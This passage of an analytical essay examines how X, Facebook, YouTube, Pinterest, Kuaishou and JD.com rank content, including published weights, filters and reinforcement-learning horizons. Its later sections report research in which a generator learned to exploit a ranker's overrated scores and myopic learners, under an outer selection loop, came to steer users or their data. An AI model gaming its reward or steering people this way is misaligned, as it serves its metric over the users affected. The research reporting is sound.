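*A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists five adjustments that come between the weighted sum and the final score. The first moves posts with negative scores, like post B, into a narrow band just above zero, where they keep their order but rank below every post with a positive sum. An earlier version of the calculation, in skills.sh's *x algo scoring*, does this by adding a small constant to every positive score and squeezing the negative ones between zero and that constant. Moving negative scores above zero prevents later discounts from raising them. These discounts multiply scores by fractions, and multiplying −0.0078 by 0.75 would give −0.0059, a higher score.

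The software can then help new authors by lifting one post per request to a score that would place it around 15th or 16th. The author must have fewer than 1,000 followers and the post fewer than 1,000 impressions, and Antipov gives a maximum post age of 24 hours. By December the follower limit had reportedly risen to 50,000, and the software offered these posts only to people who read the language they were written in. X gives up a little predicted engagement to learn how people respond to posts it has little data on. A rule like this can make a myopic recommender appear to optimize for long-term results.

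The author-diversity rule reduces the scores of repeated posts by one person. The multiplier for an author's posts, counting from k = 0 for the highest-scoring one, is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

which gives 1, 0.625, 0.4375 and 0.34, and falls towards a floor of 0.25. If one author has three posts that each scored 0.10, they enter the ranking at 0.10, 0.0625 and about 0.044. Someone else's post at 0.05 now comes third.

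The system cuts a post's score by 25% unless it is an original post from an account the viewer follows, so replies and reposts by followed accounts are reduced too. Post A's score would fall from 0.0318 to 0.0239 if the viewer didn't follow its author.

Finally, the software picks a varied set from roughly the top 150 posts. It uses a determinantal point process, a method for choosing high-scoring items that differ from one another. X sets the balance between variety and score at 0.65, on a scale from 0 (only variety matters) to 1 (only scores matter). The software then re-sorts the chosen posts by score.

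Antipov describes this last step as a deliberate sacrifice of ranking score for variety. It does lower the score, but the score is only an estimate, and it is probably too high for repeated posts because Phoenix scores each post alone. That leaves out the boredom of somebody who has just read two others on the same subject. If people tire of repetition, a diversity rule corrects this error and may increase engagement, but if they would happily read all eight posts by a favorite author, it reduces engagement. The code doesn't show which is true. The values are all round numbers, so X's engineers probably chose them by judgment or from a short list of options in a test.

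Ad placement is the last step that can change the order of posts. The default software separates posts that advertisers would accept next to their ads from those they wouldn't, and after ranking it can move ordinary posts so that each ad appears beside compatible content.

### What X removes, and from whom

Unlike a discount, a filter removes a post however high its score is. Some filters do routine cleanup, removing duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts by accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing words the user has muted. If several posts from one conversation remain, the software keeps only the one with the highest score.

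A separate visibility system may allow a post, put it behind a warning or drop it, depending on safety labels. X's labels cover spam, malicious links, sexual content, violent images, abuse, hate speech, hacked accounts and impersonation, among other things. Antipov also found a label reserved for emergencies, which puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. One of the labels for civic-integrity violations can confine a post to its author's page.

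X skips 26 of the checks when the viewer follows the author, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. Many of these checks rely on classifiers that X has tuned to catch as much spam or abuse as possible, even though this means catching more innocent posts too. X accepts those mistakes when it recommends posts by strangers, since the user never asked to see them and won't miss the ones it wrongly removes. Hiding a post from someone who chose to follow its author would be a more serious mistake. If one of these classifiers labels a post, its author can therefore keep receiving likes from followers but stop reaching new readers, with no explanation on the page.

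X has begun letting users who have posted ten or more times in a month download a file listing the labels applied to their account or posts, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov describes this as a pilot covering a random group of accounts at least a year old.

Most of these measures are integrity demotions, or removals with the same purpose, and don't depend on predicted engagement. In November, X also added labels that change the value formula. Its Grok-based spam check assigns them to posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to the description in the code, a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies when X ranks the home feed. Without the reply term, post B falls from −0.0078 to −0.1578, and post A, the pleasant photograph, falls from 0.0318 to −0.0182, which moves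 it to the bottom of the feed.

Publishing the weights probably makes such labels more necessary. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned in 2023 that people could use published weights to game the system. In August, *X published the real rules of reach* advised readers to write posts that people forward, and said that you can beg for a like but not for someone to copy a link and send it. By December, X's code reportedly named a check for posts that beg people to share them this way.

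### What is running and what is only in the code

X doesn't necessarily apply every rule in the repository, because some features are off by default. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found three that X had written but not switched on: an alternative scoring mode that compares each post with the average of its batch, a rule that would show brand-new users almost nothing from accounts they don't follow, and a more elaborate method of choosing which new posts to try out. Some predictions are live but have a weight of zero. For example, the model estimates whether a user will visit the author's profile, but this estimate doesn't affect the post's score.

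By December X had reportedly built a 70% demotion for posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, if the posts attract more than seven reposts per 100 likes or unusually many clicks on links. X had left the demotion switched off. It is labeled "negativity" in the code, presumably because people who repost something without liking it often do so in anger.

It is less clear whether X acts on its labels for bait. X added them on November 19 with the feature off. Since the start of December, its software has looked up the labels for the top 200 candidates each time it builds a feed, but the public code doesn't include the final switch, which would remove the credit. X has probably turned the feature on or is about to, because it would be odd to look up the labels on every request and then ignore them.

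Commenters on Slashdot pointed out that nobody outside X can confirm that the published code is what runs on the site, and several suspected that the owner's posts get special treatment. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers had similarly complained that the January release didn't offer the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand how X works. The August release partly answers that complaint by including the weights. Some settings also differ between experimental groups, so two people may be using slightly different formulas on the same day. The weights are therefore good evidence of how X's engineers have designed the system, but weaker evidence of what any given user saw.

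### Facebook's formula for meaningful interactions

Leaked documents revealed Facebook's weights and provide a longer record of what happens when a company tries to improve its objective by hand. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions". He expected time spent and some measures of engagement to fall. Later that month he told investors that changes made in the previous quarter, including showing fewer viral videos, had already reduced time on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day.

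This meant accepting a real loss on the old proxy. Yann LeCun was presumably referring to this in 2019, when he told Russell that Facebook had dropped time spent as a criterion.

The new proxy was a points system. According to internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021 and *The Wall Street Journal* reported on, a like was worth one point, a reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment was worth 30. Multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. A long comment on a cousin's photograph is a more meaningful interaction than a tap on a button, but people also write long comments when they are furious. Publishers and political parties discovered this by trial and error, and Facebook's own researchers warned that they were reorienting their posts towards outrage because it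 now spread further.

The clearest case is Facebook's angry reaction. In 2017 the company began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Its data scientists later found that posts that drew many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. After some smaller cuts, Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. *The Washington Post* reported from the same documents that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and that their activity didn't fall.

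If Facebook had carefully tuned the angry weight to maximize engagement, removing it should have reduced engagement. Apparently the company detected no reduction. The original weight looks like a guess that the company corrected in stages, and an optimizer with guesses like that in its objective isn't getting as much engagement from its predictions as it could.

In *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, from November 2018, Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook posts get more engagement the closer they come to breaking the rules, even when people say afterwards that they didn't like them. He said this happens wherever the company draws the line, so moving the line would not solve the problem. Facebook instead trained classifiers to recognize borderline content and demoted posts more the closer they came to the line, to discourage authors from being provocative.

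Meta has since reversed much of this. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that the company had been demoting too much content because its systems predicted it might break the rules. He said Meta would end most of those demotions and require greater confidence for the rest. The company also announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and the demotions based on fact-checkers' ratings.

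The feed has also changed. Meta's *Ranking and Content* describes a mix of posts from friends, groups and pages with recommended posts from people the user may not know. A formula meant to encourage conversation among friends has fewer friends' posts to promote when more of the feed comes from strangers.

### Weaker, redirected or repaired

Some of these interventions hold the optimizer back, but changing the weights only redirects it. New weights change which posts rank highest, but the search is as thorough as before because the software still scores the same candidates, sorts them and picks the ones at the top. This applies to Facebook's 2018 points and to X cutting or raising the weight on "not interested".

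A redirection is also a repair if the new objective is closer to what people care about. Facebook meant its points system as a repair, but it seems to have made at least some public content worse. The weight on "not interested" is more plausibly a repair, because a user who presses that button directly reports that the post was unwelcome. The boost for mutual follows is a plausible repair too, since a reply to a friend is more likely to be the kind of conversation a reply weight is meant to encourage. Engagement can't be used to judge these changes, because its value as a measure is in dispute. Judging them requires other evidence, such as asking people whether they were glad to have seen the posts.

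Filters weaken the optimizer by removing options, and how much they weaken it depends on which options they remove. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates whose values follow a bell curve, the best is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the typical post. If a filter removes half of the candidates at random, the best of the remaining 500 is still 3.04 above on average. If it instead removes only the tenth with the highest values, the best one left is only about 1.28 above.

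Most spam filters presumably remove posts with little relation to how engaging they are, so a recommender can lose a lot of spam without losing much engagement. If Zuckerberg was right that engagement rises as posts get closer to breaking the rules, demotions of borderline content mainly affect the posts that a strong optimizer of engagement would find first. This makes the demotions effective when the classifier works, but it also means they reduce engagement, which is a problem for a company that still measures its success that way.

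It also means that when the classifier misses a borderline post, the post escapes the demotion and the optimizer ranks it near the top for its high predicted engagement. Authors learn which posts escape and make more like them. X's labels for bait are a response to this, and people will presumably find ways around them too.

These interventions have little effect on how far ahead the system optimizes. A weight on "not interested" changes what counts in the current ranking, and demotions affect which posts are available for it. Even with a weight on follows, which indirectly rewards later visits, the software still chooses posts for their predicted immediate result.

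## Where reinforcement learning is used and what it adds

Reinforcement learning can credit a recommendation for what the user does later, and several companies have used it in products with hundreds of millions of users. Their papers are the best public evidence on whether anyone has trained a recommender over the long horizon that Stuart Russell's mechanism requires.

### A feed as a sequence of decisions

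Reinforcement learning divides a visit into steps. At each step the software observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the action helps determine the next state. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes such a setup at Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images and videos. The state is a list of numbers summarizing the user's interests, plus the videos the software most recently showed her and how she responded to each. The action is the next video. The reward is a number based on her response, such as a weighted sum of the probabilities that she saves, watches or hides the video. The software then adds the video and her response to the state and chooses again.

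Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … that Russell described. In the earlier example of the cooking videos (a 0.30 chance of a click every time) and the conspiracy series (0.20 at first, then 0.40), γ decides which the user sees:

| γ | Return from cooking videos | Return from the series | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Cooking |
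| 0.9 | 0.30/(1 − 0.9) = 3.0 | 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.40/(1 − 0.9) = 3.8 | Series |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward n steps away has a weight of 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.35 after ten steps and 0.04 after thirty. How much time that covers depends on the length of a step. Someone can watch thirty short videos in an evening, so if each video is a step, the next day barely counts. If each step is a day, a reward ten days away still has a weight of 0.35. The designers also decide where the sequence of steps ends. RecoMind ends it when the user leaves the app, so later visits don't count, whatever the discount factor.

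Many of these systems learn a Q-value, the expected return from taking an action in a given state and choosing well afterwards. Training moves the network's estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. If the network already expects 4.0 discounted clicks from a user who has just seen the first episode, its target for showing that episode is 0.20 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.8 on average. An ordinary click predictor would have a target of 1 if she clicked and 0 if she didn't. Nearly all of the 3.8 is the network's own estimate of the future, so its errors feed back into its training.

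### Early systems at YouTube and Facebook

YouTube was using reinforcement learning by 2018. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe a model that nominated videos for the homepage and for the panel beside a playing video. It chose from millions of videos and counted rewards over the following 4 to 10 hours. The algorithm, REINFORCE, changes the model's parameters in the direction

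R ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses video a in state s, and R is the total reward that followed. Training raises the probability of choosing a video more if it led to hours of watching than if it led to a single short view.

The model was one of many that nominated candidates, and a separate ranker chose among them. The rankers that YouTube described in 2016 and 2019 scored each video mostly on its immediate results, so a video whose benefits came later could be nominated and still not be shown.

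Most of the paper deals with a different problem, that the logs came from older recommenders. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with ten items worth 1 to 10 points and a logging policy that favors the worst ones. A naive learner learns to choose each item in proportion to its value times its frequency in the logs. The best item then gets under 5% of the recommendations, while the two middle items get about 14% each. To correct this, the researchers weighted each logged example by the probability of that choice under the new policy divided by its probability under the old ones.

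In live tests, training on some deliberately varied recommendations raised viewing time by 0.07%. The correction for older policies then produced no detectable change in viewing time, although people watched 0.53% more videos. A further version, which accounted for YouTube showing several videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85% by learning better from the logs. None of these figures measures the value of a longer horizon, because the control and test models in each experiment used the same reward function.

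Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, did compare a longer horizon with YouTube's myopic recommendations. Their method, SlateQ, treats the whole set of videos on the homepage as one action. Even 100 candidates allow about 17 trillion different sets of ten, far too many to learn a value for each. SlateQ assumes that the user picks at most one video and that what happens next depends only on that video. The value of a set A is then

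Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) Q(s, i)

where P(i | s, A) is the probability that the user picks video i from the set. This resembles X's value formula, except that training supplies the multiplier that X's staff write by hand.

The researchers framed the problem around a single session and report a significant improvement in engagement in a live experiment on YouTube. But the live version estimated each video's value by assuming that the existing recommender would make all later choices. It could favor the first episode of a series if that recommender tended to follow it with the second, but it couldn't plan a new sequence, although repeated rounds of training could build one gradually.

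Facebook applied reinforcement learning to a much simpler choice, whether to send a notification or drop it. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) explains that the company had filtered notifications with a weighted sum of predictions, much as X ranks posts. That method can favor people who would have opened the app anyway. Suppose one user would visit today with probability 0.90 without a notification and 0.92 with one, while another would go from 0.20 to 0.35. The first user may be more likely to click, but the notification raises the second user's chance of visiting much more. The new policy compared Q(send) with Q(drop) and sent the notification only if the difference was large enough. Its reward counted activity on Facebook and subtracted a penalty for each notification.

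The policy replaced the supervised system for some types of notification. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions but give no percentages. In the A/B test, the policy at first performed as well as the old system, then outperformed it as it retrained each day on data it had generated. An automatic controller kept the proportion of notifications sent close to the old system's, so the gain probably came from choosing better moments to send them rather than from sending more. A similar policy for people who manage Facebook pages learned from several weeks of data, and the daily, weekly and monthly activity of those people rose. Facebook was therefore training some software to bring people back over weeks, but that software could not choose what they saw when they opened Facebook.

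### Recent tests at Pinterest and Kuaishou

The largest recent gain in engagement comes from Pinterest's RecoMind. The team trained its policy on a simulated user, built from an existing kind of model that predicts immediate responses. The reward at each step was the predicted probability of a save. With a discount factor of 0.75, the weights on all present and future steps add up to at most 4, so the policy mainly optimizes for the next few videos. In an A/B test on 40 million users, watches of at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%, the number of videos watched by 8.85% and saves by 3.69%.

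The baseline was a greedy policy that ranked videos only by the predicted probability of a save. Both policies pursued the same reward, so comparing them is a good test of the effect of a longer horizon. But a company wouldn't normally rank videos by saves alone, and a value formula that gave some weight to watching would probably have captured part of the gain without reinforcement learning.

Videos watched rose faster than saves, so saves per video watched fell by nearly 5%. We would expect this if the policy accepts a lower chance of a save now to keep users in the app, where they can save more videos later. But users may also save a smaller share of videos as a session goes on, in which case longer sessions alone would lower the average.

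The simulation also limited what the policy could learn about influencing people. Its summary of the user's interests stayed fixed during a session, and only the list of recent videos and responses changed. The policy could learn that a third video on the same subject makes people leave, but not that a video changes someone's tastes a month later.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, tried a much longer horizon. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats each pair of a user and an author as a separate sequence. Each step is one interaction between them, and the next may be weeks away. Separate networks estimate the future clicks, substantial views, follows and virtual gifts that the pair will produce. The policy, RLIV-UA, influences the choice of videos only indirectly, by setting a multiplier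 on the existing ranker's score for each candidate video. There are usually fewer than 300 candidates.

Kuaishou tested it on 20% of users of its short-video feed in late 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131%. Weekly retention, the share of users who come back each week, rose by 0.021%, or roughly two more returning users in every 10,000. Li and colleagues consider even a 0.02% gain highly significant at the company's scale. They may be right commercially, but the average user's behavior changed very little.

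In a test on live streams in Kwai, the company's overseas app, revenue rose 38.64% (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). Only about one training example in 10,000 includes a gift, so a few heavy spenders could probably change the total a lot.

The effect was far larger in simulation, where RLIV-UA produced more than six times as much watch time per session as an ordinary ranking model. The comparison with the live test isn't exact, because the live policy only adjusted the scores of a mature production system. Still, the gap is a good reason not to estimate the size of a real effect from simulated users.

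### Reinforcement learning with a horizon of one item

Companies have also begun to use reinforcement learning to train generative recommenders, which produce the code for an item token by token, as a language model produces text. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, describe one at the online retailer JD.com. The model first learns to reproduce the next item in each customer's history. It then generates 50 candidates for a customer, and a production ranker gives each a reward r based on its predicted chance of a click. Training compares each reward with the others in the group:

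advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation

It makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

If the only candidates were the cooking video at 0.30 and the first episode of the series at 0.20, the average would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.05. The advantages would be +1 and −1, so training would favor the cooking video. The calculation omits the 0.40 chance of a click on later episodes, so this use of reinforcement learning is as short-sighted as an ordinary click predictor. The 50 candidates are alternatives for one position rather than a sequence, so there is no next state and no future reward to discount.

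Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) describe the same limitation in two deployed systems, OxygenREC and Kuaishou's generative recommender OneRec. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, they write that both systems achieve consistency with the ranker rather than optimize long-term reward. Such training can still make the ranking stack a stronger optimizer of immediate engagement, because more of the items that the ranker would score highly reach it.

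Reinforcement learning can also make recommendations worse. When Xu and colleagues trained the model on the ranker's scores alone, the average click score of its top suggestion rose from 0.123 to 0.140. But the model's top ten included the customer's actual next item less often (10.4% of the time, down from 11.0%), and the share of generated codes that matched no real product rose from 0.08% to 0.89%. The ranker had been trained on customers' responses to products that JD.com had already shown them, so its scores for other products were unreliable, and the model learned to produce suggestions that the ranker overrated.

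AdaGRPO uses the reward only when the generator is unsure and the ranker clearly separates the right item from irrelevant ones. In a live test, it raised effective item page views by 0.43%. A version that applied the reward to every example did better on the ranker's click scores, but its 0.09% gain in a separate live test was not statistically significant.

Like JD.com's system, RecoMind takes its rewards from a model that predicts only immediate responses. JD.com's training stops after one item, but RecoMind adds up the rewards over a simulated session, so its policy can give up one save now for several later.

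### Longer horizons from ordinary prediction

A supervised model can have a longer horizon than RecoMind if its label covers a longer period. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) trained one of Pinterest's rankers to also predict the probability that a user will save an item and return to it within about a week. They used the usual cross-entropy loss. In a test with 24 million users, the number of active users rose by 0.1% over two months.

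Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that people who return to saved items might have been active anyway. Prediction alone can't establish whether returning makes people more active, but a randomized test showed that ranking by the prediction made people slightly more active.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to Pinterest's homepage, search, related items and notifications. To find good proxies for retention, the researchers looked at people who used the app on at most one day a week. About 4% of them later used it at least three days a week for two weeks. Saving items and exploring subjects in depth tended to come before this change. Skimming many subjects did not, once the researchers adjusted for how much each person had seen.

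They turned these findings into rewards. One reward is a discounted sum of actions later in the session, such as saves, downloads and screenshots, and ordinary rankers learn to predict this sum. On the homepage, a version based on downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36%. Weekly active users rose by about 0.1%.

Another is a penalty for items that people open and quickly abandon. Its first version counted anything under one second as abandoned. The homepage's overall numbers improved, and only by continuing to measure did the team find that less frequent users became less engaged and less likely to return over a longer period. The penalty had worked as a proxy for retention among regular users but not among the rest. The team shortened the threshold to half a second and adjusted the weight, after which successful sessions rose by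 0.16% and time spent by 0.35%.

The remaining reward gives extra training weight to items a user engages with that differ from her established interests. Pinterest used it to encourage people to develop new uses for the app, and the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of use rose by 0.18%. That rise may reflect both changed preferences and people finding things they would always have liked. Russell predicted pressure to make people more predictable, whereas this reward favors broader interests. Pinterest's staff chose that direction, so the result is weak evidence of what a policy would learn to do if they rewarded it only for retention.

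### Comparing the gains

These are the main live results for which the companies gave figures:

| System | Horizon | What it controls | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's REINFORCE (Chen and colleagues) | 4–10 hours | Nominations from millions of videos | The same model with a simpler correction | 0.85% in viewing time |
| RecoMind (Ben Ayed and colleagues) | One session | Order of retrieved videos | Ranking by predicted saves alone | 15.81% in long watches |
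| RLIV-UA (Li and colleagues) | Repeated contact with an author | A multiplier on ranking scores | Existing ranking | 0.131% in watch time |
| Predicted revisits (Jiang and colleagues) | About a week | Part of the ranking score | Existing ranking | 0.1% in active users |
| Downstream rewards (Wang and colleagues) | Rest of the session | Part of the ranking score | Existing ranking | 0.36% in successful sessions |
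| AdaGRPO (Xu and colleagues) | One item | Generated candidates | Existing system | 0.43% in item page views |

The 120-fold difference between the gains reported for RecoMind and RLIV-UA is not a measure of their relative effectiveness. A policy can make ten-second watches much more common without adding much to the total time people spend. RecoMind also reordered the whole set of candidates and was compared with an unusually narrow baseline, while RLIV-UA adjusted the output of a system that Kuaishou had presumably been improving for years, which would leave less room for further gains.

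Results from the same company can be just as hard to compare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that YouTube's gains can't be added together, because each improvement to its model entered the production system and became the control for the next test. JD.com ran its two live tests in different weeks of March against different controls. Companies are also more likely to publish methods that worked.

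When companies added a longer horizon to a full production system, broad measures such as total time spent or active users typically rose by a few tenths of a percent or less. That figure includes only what the longer horizon added to the effect of the existing ranking system.

### What keeps horizons short

Rewards that arrive late are hard to learn from. Suppose 80% of users return each week and a new policy raises this to 80.02%. By a standard rule of thumb, a simple A/B test would need about 64 million people in each group to detect the change reliably. The test only has to measure the policy's overall effect, while a learning algorithm has to work out which of the hundreds of videos a user saw that week made her return. Most of them probably made no difference. This supports Zach Freitas-Groff's argument that the easier gains from immediate clicks would swamp whatever an algorithm could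 gain by changing people.

Engineers can reduce the noise, but usually by giving up some of what they wanted to measure. RecoMind's policy learned steadily when its reward was the predicted probability of a save. When the researchers replaced this with a simulated yes-or-no outcome, the policy had not improved after 500,000 samples.

Logs from older policies become harder to learn from as the horizon grows, because the correction multiplies one ratio for every step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, that session gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A few sessions with large weights can then dominate training. YouTube kept only the ratio for the current choice and capped it at about 20. Raising the cap to about 148 reduced viewing time by 0.52%. With this simplification, as in SlateQ's live test, the policy learns which video to show now if the older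 recommenders choose the rest.

Matveev and colleagues keep several of these ratios when they train a music recommender with a discount factor of 0.9. Their method did better than next-item prediction on estimated session reward, but they tested it only offline. The logs don't record how listeners would have responded to other songs, so the researchers had to train another model to predict those responses in order to estimate the policy's return.

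Missing records are also a problem. Kuaishou could reconstruct only 47% of consecutive interactions between users and authors from its logs, so it used another network to predict the missing next states.

Large action sets make all of this harder, because most users have never seen most items. An algorithm learning a game can play millions of rounds against itself, but a recommender has to show a video to a real person to find out how she responds. Choosing at random from the whole catalog would produce many bad or inappropriate recommendations, so YouTube showed some of the videos its model gave the highest probability and sampled the others from a longer list of likely ones. RecoMind explored inside its simulation, where bad choices don't reach users but the responses are only predictions.

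Companies have mostly limited either the horizon, meaning how far ahead the system looks, or the number of choices. Facebook's system for page notifications looked weeks ahead but had only two possible actions. Kuaishou's policy follows a user's relationship with the app indefinitely but only adjusts a score. YouTube's model chose from millions of videos but looked only a few hours ahead. Pinterest's model predicts revisits over a week for a large set of items, but it scores each item separately and doesn't plan a sequence. Russell describes a strategy of changing a user's behavior over a long period through the choice of many videos. That strategy needs both a long horizon and a large set of actions, and none of these systems clearly has both.

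### How much deployment is still myopic

In *Recommender Ecosystems* (2024), Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz wrote that much research and deployment still focused on "local, myopic optimization". Boutilier had helped develop one of the exceptions, SlateQ, five years earlier. More recent work is mostly consistent with this assessment. Ben Ayed and colleagues (2025) described reinforcement learning in very large recommenders as scarce, and Matveev and colleagues (2026) wrote that recommenders typically optimize immediate signals such as clicks.

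There is now fairly good evidence that not all deployed recommenders are myopic. Pinterest has put longer-term rewards into rankers across its main products, YouTube made its REINFORCE model part of its production system, and Facebook replaced a supervised notification filter with a policy trained on later activity. Russell was right that companies train some recommenders for more than the next click. But their published work doesn't show that this is the normal way to train a feed, and most of the reward horizons run from a few hours to about a week.

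Boutilier and colleagues use "local" to mean that a system ignores how a recommendation to one user affects others. Their example has eight users and two creators, and a creator who attracts fewer than four users leaves. Five users prefer the first creator, some only slightly, and three prefer the second. If the recommender gives everyone their favorite, the second creator leaves and three people lose the work they liked best. Sending the second creator one user who only slightly prefers the first would keep both creators, and that user would lose almost nothing. The rewards in the deployed systems above don't encourage this, because each reward comes from a single user.

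## How retraining and A/B tests can extend a short-sighted model

A model that predicts only the next click can still end up serving a longer-term goal. If a company decides which new versions to keep by how many people come back over several weeks, that selection process has a longer horizon than the models themselves.

Suppose a company tests two recommenders on the user from the earlier example, who can watch a cooking video or start a conspiracy series. Both rank videos by predicted clicks. Version A correctly gives the first episode a 0.20 chance of a click and the cooking video a 0.30 chance, so it shows the cooking video. Version B has a flaw that makes it overestimate clicks on first episodes, so it gives this one a 0.35 chance and shows it. As before, the series brings in 4.2 expected clicks over this visit and the next ten, compared with 3.3 for cooking videos. If the company counts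 clicks over the whole period, it launches B. Neither version had an incentive to change what the user would click on later, and the company may never learn that B did so.

### Hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study algorithms that change the data they will later receive. They say an algorithm has an incentive for a behavior if that behavior would improve its performance. The incentive is revealed if the algorithm would learn the behavior more often than chance given unlimited capacity and training, and hidden if it wouldn't. In these terms, ordinary supervised training hides a click predictor's incentive to make its users more predictable.

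The researchers built two tests simple enough that a learner should act on any incentive its training reveals. In one, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by one point. Always defecting averages −1/2 a round, compared with 0 for always cooperating. The discount factor is zero, so a properly myopic learner should defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it means training has favored future rewards.

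In the other test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero. If it guesses above 0.5 for one, the other will not vary in the next round. That guess adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but it reduces later error by more than that if the other number's variance is larger than the added error. A myopic learner should guess zero for both.

Learners almost always passed after ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The rewards and the myopic learners were unchanged, but many of the learners now failed. Failures were more common with larger populations (they tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and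 more frequent copying.

Cooperation emerged partly because the outer loop compared learners after the benefits of earlier moves had arrived. But it also appeared when the loop copied learners after every round, using only that round's reward. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward tends to be higher and the loop copies it. Even Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop could pick up this correlation. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers gave it a favorable starting point. Setting the horizon to zero in the code therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behavior.

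The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. This cut failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in small populations with very short intervals, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article increased that user type's interest in the subject, and user types that were more interested in the top article became a larger share of the audience. Twenty small networks learned to predict clicks, each with its own copy of the audience, and the outer loop copied the most accurate networks every ten steps. Over 20 trials, the loop made the networks accurate sooner. It also made the audience's makeup and interests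 change faster, and increased the overall change in interests. Networks trained with the loop caused more change than equally accurate networks trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, but less when accuracy was low.

Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes in users here, and without the outer loop it mainly slowed learning. The researchers think the method is unsuitable because the copies of the audience become different, and the best predictions for one may be wrong for another.

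The simulated users change because the researchers wrote rules that make them change, as the paper stresses. The results also depended on the mix of users changing faster than the users' interests did. The loop selected for accuracy, and a network can become more accurate by driving away people who are hard to predict. A company that selects for retention would count those departures as a loss. The experiments are good evidence that an outer loop can undo the short-sightedness of the learners inside it, but they are much weaker evidence about which changes in users a company's own loop would favor.

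### Feedback without a search

Retraining can also change what users do, even when no one compares versions of the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. A recommender does this whenever it places a video prominently because of a high predicted click rate, and more people click on the video as a result.

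Write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ, and L(θ, D) for the model's average loss on data D. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model faces the data that it produces itself:

stable: θₛ minimizes L(θ, D(θₛ))

optimal: θₒ minimizes L(θ, D(θ))

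One of the paper's examples, a biased coin, can be restated in terms of clicks. Suppose a user clicks on a video with probability 0.60 when the model predicts 0.50, and every 0.10 added to the prediction raises the true probability by 0.02. Retraining moves the prediction to 0.60, which raises the true probability to 0.62. Further retraining moves the prediction to 0.62, then 0.624, and it eventually settles at 0.625. At this stable point, the prediction equals the true probability and the average squared error is 0.2344.

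A model that predicted 0.667 would do slightly better. The true probability would rise to 0.633, so the model would be overconfident, but the user would be a little more predictable and the average error would fall to 0.2333. Retraining can't find this model. Retraining on data collected while it was running would lower the prediction to 0.633, and further rounds would move it back towards 0.625.

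Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two ways of reducing the loss, learning and steering. Learning fits the model to people's existing behavior, which corresponds to the direct effect in the gradient given earlier. Steering, the indirect effect, changes their behavior so that the model predicts it better. The survey compares a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data the model produces never contradict it, even if another model would have a lower loss.

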